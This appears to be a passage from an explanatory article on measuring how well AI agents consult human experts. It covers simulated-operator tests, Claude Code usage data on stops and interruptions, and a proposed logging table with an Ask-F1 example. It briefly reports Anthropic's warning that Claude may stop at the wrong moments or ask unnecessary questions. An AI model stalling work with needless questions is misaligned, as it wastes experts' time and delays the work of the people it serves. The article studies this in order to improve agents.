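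Such a test can discourage good habits. The simulated human addresses at most one blocker per question, so an agent that combines two related questions to save an engineer's time gets only one answer. The simulated human also tells the agent when a question is irrelevant, whereas a busy engineer might guess or answer a slightly different question.

Real people are less forthcoming than simulated ones, as Tang and colleagues found when 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. The participants' messages were also about a third shorter. The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulator, which omitted the fact 48% of the time.

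But the participants weren't experts either. They read the missing facts from notes, and software checked each plan for them, so they also always had the right answer. None of these tests shows what an agent does when an expert is honestly mistaken.

A team can build that into its own test by giving each simulated person only part of the knowledge. In the payments case, the analyst would know the intended limit but take ten minutes to reply. The on-call engineer would reply at once that the change was routine, but would be guessing, because most changes are. The agent passes if it asks how the engineer knows, treats the reply as weak evidence and waits for the analyst. Other versions can include a person who answers "I don't know" and one who agrees with whatever cause the agent suggests. The team should also run a few sessions with its real experts to check that the simulated replies resemble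 theirs.

### How often a deployed agent asks

Usage data can show how people and agents behave outside a test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that, in a sample of about 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons Claude Code stopped and people interrupted, as classified by Claude.

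| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
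| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Stops to gather diagnostic information are the closest to consultation. Most of the others are clarifications or requests for access or approval.

The interruptions are more useful for finding missed questions. In nearly a third of them, people gave Claude Code context or corrections that it lacked, and it could have asked for some of this information. The data can't show how much, and it leaves out every case where nobody was watching. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so asking many questions isn't evidence of good judgement.

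Interruptions may rise because users have gained experience, even if the agent isn't getting worse. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. A team that tracks interruptions should therefore compare people with similar experience.

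### What to log

Anthropic recommends that developers monitor agents after release, because pre-release tests can't show how people will work with them. A useful log for an agent that consults experts would cover the following.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor figure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Useful questions | Share of questions whose answer changed the agent's next step or its conclusion | The agent asks too much or asks the wrong things |
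| Missed questions | Facts that people volunteered or a later review uncovered, and that someone available could have supplied | The agent doesn't notice gaps |
| Avoidable questions | Share of questions whose answer was in a record the agent could read | The agent searches too little first |
| Timing | Work the agent had to discard after each answer, and the wait for each reply | The agent asks too late |
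| First conclusion | Share that were right before anyone corrected the agent | People's corrections are hiding poor questions |
| Quality of answers | Share that proved right, for each person and subject, with "I don't know" and silence counted separately | The agent asks the wrong people |
| Burden | Questions and minutes per expert per week | Experts may stop answering carefully |

Suppose the agent asks 60 questions in three months and 36 of the answers change what it does. Reviews find 12 more facts it should have asked for. Its precision is 36/60, or 60%, and its recall is 36/48, or 75%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 67%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 85%, so a change of a few points from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of a real change.

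Reviews find only the gaps that someone noticed. To look for others, the team can randomly pick a few investigations in which the agent asked nobody and have an expert examine them when there is no time pressure. If the expert finds that a question would have changed the conclusion in three of 30, the agent is probably missing something in about one in ten of the investigations where it asks nobody, though the sample is small.

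The team should also record which model, instructions and question tool the agent used in each investigation. Changing any of them can alter the results as much as it did for Codex, so an average of results from before and after a change would describe neither version of the agent.
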